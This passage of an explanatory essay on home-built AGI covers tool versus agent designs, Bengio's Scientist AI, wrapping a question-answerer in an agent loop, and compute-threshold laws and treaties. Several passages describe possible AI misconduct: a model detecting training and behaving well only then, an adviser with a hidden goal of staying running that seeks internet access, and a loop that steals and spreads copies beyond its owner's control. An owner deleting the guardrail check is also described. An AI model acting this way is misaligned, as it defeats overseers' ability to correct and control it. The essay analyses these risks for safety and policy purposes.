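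The theorem takes only a few lines of algebra. Nearly all the uncertainty is in C and R, and nobody has measured either. A real network's errors are also not independent, since one false belief about a chemical could make the system underestimate the danger in all 30 answers. In a simpler example from the same paper, the system's forecasts push a point left or right along a line. Consequence invariance stops the system from steering the point to a chosen place on one side, but not from always pulling it back to the middle.

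The paper acknowledges most of its limits. It does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the predictor. It specifies what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished method for achieving it. People also have to define the harm that the guardrail checks for. The network might also hold knowledge that it can't put into words and that no question would reveal.

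LawZero's other work is also not yet a finished product. The publications it lists include an experiment on existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, about the size that fits on a gaming graphics card. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity while they read one sentence of a text, and the models could often identify that sentence perfectly. They could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers sometimes use during training. A model might therefore be able to detect when it is in training and behave well only then. This adds to the case for a training method that gives the model no incentive to behave differently during training.

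Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, reports that Bengio now thinks the same predictor could form the core of a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the design will work in practice, or that it will be ready before the leading companies' agents make it irrelevant. Even if the design works, its guarantees would apply to a home AGI only if the inventor had used it, and an outsider would have to inspect the training to confirm that.

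### Tools, agents and services

The idea of building an intelligent system that never acts is much older than LawZero. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell was deciding whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he criticised its researchers for assuming that an AGI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person but has no goal that would lead it to trick anyone into taking them.

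Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. The tool then displays that action with its likely effects and some alternatives, while the agent carries it out. He argued that almost all software can run as a tool, so people should expect AGI to be able to as well. In his view, a tool has no wants, so it would not be trying to escape confinement.

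Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that plenty of software already acts without human approval, such as the software that adjusts a car's fuel mixture and trading programs that buy and sell within microseconds. He also thought that "just display the plan" hid most of the difficulty. A program can't score every possible plan for a hard problem, so it has to search inventively, and its designers can't foresee what it will find. If it proposes a DNA sequence that will supposedly cure cancer, nobody can check the answer by reading it. The designers could program it to choose explanations that people find convincing, but then it would be selecting its words for their effect on people.

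Drexler suggested that designers could avoid rewarding a system for persuasive wording by scoring each plan on what would happen if the client followed it, regardless of how likely the client is to accept it. He admits that commercial pressure may still favour advice that people like to hear.

Drexler's broader proposal was to picture advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than a single mind. Each service would have a limited job, such as translation, and some would develop new services. Together they could do anything an AGI could. Agents would be among their products, but progress would not depend on them. He did not think this made the world safe, since the same services could help somebody build a dangerous agent. His proposal describes an industry better than a home computer, where one general model would do all the jobs and nobody else would review its work.

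The strongest argument against relying on tools came from the essayist Gwern. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful and probably more intelligent.

Requiring a person's approval makes an AI less useful partly because it limits speed. If approval takes half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the speed. People may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans left most of the play to the program but still helped a lot by choosing among its suggestions. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

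On intelligence, Gwern argues that a system that can choose its actions can also choose what to study, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem. An agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool.

Events since then have mostly supported Gwern on usefulness, as the leading companies now compete to sell agents. The point about intelligence is harder to judge because the evidence is mixed. Language models still get most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, which is how a tool would learn, but later training in which they attempt tasks has made them much better at long tasks.

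Karnofsky considered that somebody might build an agent anyway to get ahead of competitors, and he proposed security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. A company can apply such measures in its own data centre, but in a private home usually only the owner can.

### What the owner can add

Suppose that an inventor has followed all this advice, and that the home system only answers questions. Its owner can still turn it into an agent with a short program:

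1. Ask the system which step to take next towards a goal, given the record so far.
2. Carry out the answer as a command on the computer.
3. Add the result to the record.
4. Return to step 1.

Bengio and colleagues warn that people could misuse a Scientist AI by building a program that uses its answers to pursue a goal, deliberately or without realising what they had made. A Scientist AI only returns probabilities, so the program would need another model to suggest actions. It could then use the Scientist AI to estimate how likely each suggestion was to achieve the goal, and carry out the best one. With 20 suggestions at each step, a task of 200 steps would need 4,000 estimates, which would take about 11 hours at ten seconds each.

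An owner who had the files could get around the guardrail, because it is in a separate program where they could raise the threshold α or delete the check. LawZero's safeguards are meant to keep the model from acquiring goals of its own, and they might do that without protecting against a goal that the owner types in.

The loop also brings back instrumental convergence. A good plan for a three-week job includes keeping the computer on, even though the model has no wish to keep running, and a good plan for making money may include acquiring more computers. *Tools want to become agents* extends the argument to advice. If an owner asks a tool for the best plan, and the tool is the owner's most powerful resource, an honest system that wants nothing could still recommend letting the tool run things, because that may be the best plan.

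One reply is that a loop doesn't make a competent agent. A system that has only learned to answer questions has no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. If one uncorrected mistake ruins a task of 200 steps, the chance of success depends heavily on how reliable each step is:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 200 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 82% |

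Gwern's argument that a trained agent should beat a tool wired into a loop supports this reply. So does some evidence from hacking tests, where GLM-5.2 stalled a third of the way through a simulated attack. On the other side, a good harness enabled a small model to spread through most of a test network, and Astra's score on unfamiliar games rose by more than half when its harness preserved its reasoning.

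The reply is fairly convincing for a weak model but fails for the system the inventor claims to have. Deciding what to do next and noticing that the last step went wrong are intellectual tasks. If the system can do any such task as well as a competent adult, it can do these when the loop prompts it. If it can't, that is evidence against the claim that it is general. An examiner can test this in a day or so by putting the system in an ordinary published harness and giving it a long, harmless job on an isolated computer.

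The table also shows how suddenly the situation could change. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% might look like a minor improvement in a question-answering system, but it would make the same loop about six times as likely to finish. *LLMs as a planning overhang* similarly argues that planners without goals are not themselves the threat but will make agents more powerful when agents arrive. On this view, each better question-answering model that people download also makes the agents they could build from it more capable.

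### Four systems on the same computer

Four imaginary systems illustrate the differences. Each system's owner asks it for $100,000 by the end of the month.

| System | Capability | Autonomy | Goals | Access | Main route to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline adviser | Expert in most fields | None | None | A screen | Misuse by the owner |
| Adviser in a loop | The same | Works alone for weeks | Whatever the owner types | Internet and a bank account | Misuse, accident or loss of control |
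| Small agent | Like today's home-sized models | Works alone for hours | Whatever the owner types | Internet and a bank account | Fraud and simple break-ins |
| Adviser with a hidden goal | Expert in most fields | None | To keep running, learned by accident in training | A screen | Misaligned advice |

**The offline adviser** writes a plan and estimates its chance of success. If the plan involves deceiving customers, an honest owner will notice and ask for another. A dishonest owner can follow it, but must carry out every step themselves. This limits the harm most when the plan requires many hours of work or a laboratory, and least when the owner lacks only one piece of knowledge.

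**The adviser in a loop** has the same knowledge, but nobody reads the plan before the program carries it out. If the owner forgot to rule out theft, and theft has the best chance of success, the loop will steal. It may also rent or break into other computers to help it succeed. Once copies are running elsewhere, the owner may be unable to stop them. People would then have lost control of an AI whose only goal came from a person.

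**The small agent** has the same freedom but gets stuck on the difficult steps. It will probably end up sending scam messages or trying common passwords, and a single copy won't do much damage. It is safer than the adviser in a loop only because it is less capable, and the owner could change that by downloading a better model.

**The adviser with a hidden goal** recommends a plan that would probably work. The plan includes connecting the system to the internet and giving it its own account. An honest adviser might recommend the same thing for good reasons, so the owner can't tell from the advice whether the system has a hidden goal. LawZero's training method is designed to prevent this case. As long as the owner refuses to give the system access, it can do little except keep trying to persuade them, so access matters even when the system's goals are bad.

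The offline adviser is a counterexample to the view that capability alone makes a system dangerous, provided a careful owner keeps it offline. But a developer who publishes a model can't choose its owners. If one person in 10,000 would put the adviser in a loop with a malicious goal, about 100 of a million downloaders would do so. For a developer deciding whether to publish, capability is therefore almost all that matters. If an inventor keeps the system secret, it matters just as much who the inventor is and who else could get the file.

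## Laws and treaties that measure computing power

A government that wants to examine dangerous models before anyone publishes them has to decide which developers to watch. Under most AI safety laws, this depends on how much computation a developer used in training. That criterion makes sense only while dangerous AI takes a lot of computation to build, and it could easily exclude an AGI built at home.

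Governments sort models by the computation used to train them because developers can estimate it in advance. They would rather sort by ability, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the burden on industry is small, because only a few companies can train a frontier model and each does so once or twice a year.

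### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, though some open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

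The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules.

California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The model's developer must publish a report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

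New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A revenue test spares universities and start-ups, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a system is. The test would miss a home inventor who had an AGI but no customers, and therefore no revenue.

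Chip export controls limit computing power by restricting who can buy advanced chips. A country that can't buy many will struggle to train frontier models or run many copies of them. The controls are practical because so few companies can make the chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and that only ASML makes the machines needed to print them. But DeepSeek trained a strong model despite restricted access to chips. Export controls also can't stop a finished model from crossing a border, because someone can download a 15 GB file in minutes and run it on a gaming card already in the country.

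### Where a home-sized model falls

The European Commission estimates training computation with the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens. The 6 comes from the operations needed per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Two of the Commission's examples are small models trained on 36 trillion tokens. If Alibaba used that much text for a 27-billion-parameter model like Qwen3.8-27B, the total would be

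6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| Rule | Threshold | The 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | 58 times the threshold |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | 58% of the threshold |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ FLOP | 6% of the threshold |
| California and New York, large developer | $500 million in revenue | Alibaba exceeds it, but a home inventor would not |

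The model would need about 62 trillion tokens to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about 620 trillion to reach California's threshold. The estimate leaves out later training, such as reinforcement learning, and the computing used to generate private training data. EU rules count both. If together they added 72% to the estimate, the model would cross the EU threshold but remain far below California's.

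Byrnes guesses that training a system by the method he hopes for would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is below all the computing thresholds and a fifth of the EU's lowest.

EU law has a partial remedy. The European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, however little computation it took, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026. A model below 10²³ FLOP also counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks, as an AGI could. But the definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research before putting them on the market, and the Commission would first have to find out that the system existed.

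SB 53 gives California no similar power. Its legislators did write into the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. For now, the law only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. A state department must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

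### Computation that the laws leave out

A small model that learns from a larger one benefits from the larger one's training, but its developer doesn't have to count that training under EU rules. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters, also trained on 36 trillion tokens, writes 100 billion tokens of worked solutions for a 27-billion-parameter student:

| Stage | FLOP | Counted towards the student under EU rules? |
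|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Writing the solutions | 8 × 10²² | Yes, unless the solutions are public |
| Training the student on them | 1.6 × 10²² | Yes |

The uncounted computation is almost 900 times as large as the rest put together. Counting it can be impractical, because a developer whose student model learns from another company's model often can't know how much computation that company used. But without it, the student's total is a poor measure of what the student can do.

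A home user could do a smaller version of this with as few as 1,000 examples, and no regulator would notice. If each example is 10,000 tokens long, training a 27-billion-parameter model on all of them once takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or five and a half hours of arithmetic on an RTX 4090 at its published speed. Training needs more memory than running the model, so the user would have to adjust only a small part of the model or rent a larger machine.

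Laws also don't cover the computing power a model uses after training. A reasoning model can often get a better answer by working on a problem for longer or trying it many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing rules and finds that none of them imposes any duty based on this use.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a rough measure that would include it:

a × log(training FLOP) + b × log(inference FLOP)

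The numbers a and b set how much each kind of computation counts. If they were equal, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁶ by using a hundred times as much computation on each problem. This is only an illustration, because extra thinking time doesn't supply facts that a model never learned. The measure would also be hard to put into law, because a developer can't know how long the owner of a downloaded model will leave it running.

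*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She is right if the purpose is to catch every dangerous model. The thresholds are easier to defend as a way to find the companies most likely to be the first to discover a new danger.

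### Cheaper training helps everyone

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why those companies usually come first. Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance out of each operation. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

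This has two effects. Reaching a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can do it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model, which helps the largest developers too (the performance effect).

Suppose training a model with a new ability costs $1 billion today. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, and Pilz and colleagues report that the computation available per dollar doubles every two years. Together, these trends would divide the cost by about 4.2 each year. A company with $10 million could then train the model after a little over three years, and a person with $10,000 could do so after eight. By then, the original developer's $1 billion would pay for the same training 100,000 times over.

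Such a lead doesn't always matter. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance can reach a ceiling, as it did when programs learned to read handwritten digits almost perfectly, and smaller developers then catch up. An ability can also be dangerous well before then, and a better model may not help against it. Even an excellent predictor of protein structure might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker predictor.

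Some specialised models never needed a large developer's budget. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only 10²⁰ FLOP. An RTX 4090 running at its published speed could do that much arithmetic in two weeks. Pilz and colleagues worry that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, but a model like AlphaFold takes a thousandth of the computing power set as the EU's lowest threshold, and it isn't general-purpose.

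### Using the lag to prepare

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or careless people. They want large developers to test their models thoroughly and report what they find to governments, which would use this period to pay for defences or restrict the materials an attacker needs. The most advanced models could help, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models.

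Home models have trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months, far less than the eight years the $10,000 hobbyist in the example waits, because people at home can download a finished model instead of training one. The length of the critical period depends heavily on what developers choose to release, which is why Pilz and colleagues want developers to be cautious about publishing parameters. One cautious company can't extend the period alone if a competitor publishes a similar model.

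Six months is enough for some defences. Defenders used Mythos Preview to find many software flaws before anyone could download a similar model. Installing repairs in every hospital and water company takes much longer, as does passing a law.

A breakthrough by a small team is a more serious objection, because it might leave no critical period. Pilz and colleagues assume that computation mainly determines a model's abilities. If Byrnes is right that a small group could reach superintelligence with little equipment, no large company will have met the danger first, and no stronger model will be available for defence. But Greenblatt expects large clusters to run early versions of any new method, in which case there should be more than a year of warning.

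Governments can start preparing before this dispute is settled. They already know that hospitals run old software and that someone making a pathogen needs biological materials, so waiting for a laboratory to announce a dangerous model wastes time.

### MIRI's treaty

Some researchers would rather stop the dangerous models from being built anywhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would make training illegal above a set limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Only the lowest limit would ban training a new model like the 27-billion-parameter one above.

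That limit comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI. Their aim is to prevent superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead the agreement and enforce these rules:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only approved methods.
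- Groups of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips must be in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Nobody may do research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, or that would improve AI chips.

An ordinary gaming computer would remain legal, since someone would have to connect 54 RTX 4090s to exceed the memory limit. People could also keep running the open models they already had, because Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop them.

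The research ban exists largely because of home computers. If the computation needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall just as fast to provide the same protection. It would reach a single chip in two and a half years, or in about 11 months at the twentyfold annual rate in another MIRI estimate. After that, governments would have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

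Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, so they could train Byrnes's hypothetical system in two weeks. The training would need the inspectors' approval, but they might never hear of it because sixteen chips would be within the unmonitored limit. The treaty could prevent this only if its research ban stopped the work that led to the method. According to the proposal, the ban might have to cover brain-inspired AI.

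Scher and colleagues would enforce the ban through interviews, whistle-blowers, auditors inside some organisations and checks on where researchers work. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. That might be few enough to monitor the known experts, but inspectors might not know about an inventor working alone. Such an inventor's hardware would also be hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but think it may be quite difficult to find those with fewer than 100.

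Scher and colleagues model much of their treaty on nuclear agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still got them. Scher and colleagues say that their treaty can't allow even one such failure. Preventing the spread of a computer program would also be harder, because a program, unlike a bomb, doesn't need rare materials.

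The restrictions would have immediate drawbacks. People would lose whatever benefits more capable general AI would have brought, companies would lose money, and inspections could expose secrets. A government with the power to track researchers could use it against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence under human control could give a handful of people unrivalled power. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, governments would get the new powers long before anyone benefited from the restrictions.

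The treaty would also do little about a home AGI that already existed, because it controls training. According to the proposal, once someone has trained a system that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would need to control its use as well.

### Going back to the computers of 1985

Joshua Cogliati considered a much stricter limit in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, where he compared the problem to handling uranium. Engineers know how much uranium they can safely put in one place, but nobody knows how much computing power is safe to give an unknown program.

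He is almost certain that a Commodore 64, a home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, could not run a dangerous AGI. A vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit without compression, even before adding any definitions. Nor would a simple simulation of a cube with ten molecules along each side. Recording three quantities for each molecule, in three dimensions, at the beginning and end takes

1,000 molecules × 9 numbers × 2 states × 4 bytes = 72,000 bytes

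and the computer has only 65,536. Cogliati concludes that such a machine could neither talk well enough to manipulate people nor model the world well enough to escape.

Cogliati thinks a Cray-1, a 1975 supercomputer with 8 megabytes of memory, is probably safe too, because programmers have had that much computing power for decades without creating AGI. This is weaker evidence, since they may not have found the right program. He later suggested that 2 megabytes was very likely safe, and that typical 1985 home computers, such as the Atari 520ST with its 512 kilobytes, almost certainly were. He said he would happily give up his modern computer if that removed the danger, but he didn't know what humanity should do.

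The limit would have to be far lower than the power of a dangerous machine, because people could connect many small computers. Cogliati suggests making it at least a thousand times lower. A disk that the computer controls would also count as slow memory. Governments could fairly easily stop factories from making fast chips, since the equipment is specialised, but they would also have to collect the computers that people already own. Cogliati thinks this might just create a black market.

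The strongest argument against the plan is that it would harm and endanger everyone who obeyed it. Hospitals, banks, weather forecasters and vaccine researchers would lose the computers they rely on. Laptops are easy to hide, and anyone who kept an ordinary one would have thousands of times as much memory as the authorities looking for it. If that person built an AGI, nobody would have a machine capable of defending against it. The plan therefore works only if almost nobody cheats.

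### Safeguards that don't depend on hardware

Other measures work the same way whether an attacker uses a data centre or a gaming computer, because they protect the target or control something else the attacker needs.

**Protecting likely targets.** Repairing a software flaw stops attacks on that flaw, regardless of which AI planned them. Backups and manual controls help when an attack succeeds anyway. But attackers look for organisations that haven't installed the repairs, and these often have the least money. Governments could pay for the work.

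**Screening DNA orders.** Someone who wants to make a virus from a digital design usually has to buy DNA. Pilz and colleagues recommend that suppliers screen these orders and that governments control some laboratory equipment, so that knowing how to make a virus isn't enough to make one. A supplier can compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening fails if the customer can find a supplier that doesn't do it, or if an AI has designed a sequence that doesn't resemble any on the list.

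**Checking identities.** An AI that earns money or rents servers needs accounts. Banks and cloud companies can ask for proof of who is opening an account, which would make it harder for an AI to support copies of itself. These checks would not help against copies on hacked home computers, or against an owner who lets the AI use their name.

**Liability.** A court could make the owner of a home AGI pay for the damage it does, and perhaps also a company that carelessly published the model. This gives both a reason to be careful, even if the government doesn't know about the system in advance. But few people could pay for $1 billion of damage, and a victim may never find out which AI was responsible. Compulsory insurance would help cover large claims, but only for owners who admit to having such a system.

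Scher and colleagues don't think defences like these are enough, because they expect superintelligence to produce at least one catastrophic technology that people can't defend against in time. That is plausible for a system that can invent new kinds of weapon, but less convincing for a home AGI about as capable as a competent adult, which would mostly have to rely on methods defenders already know.
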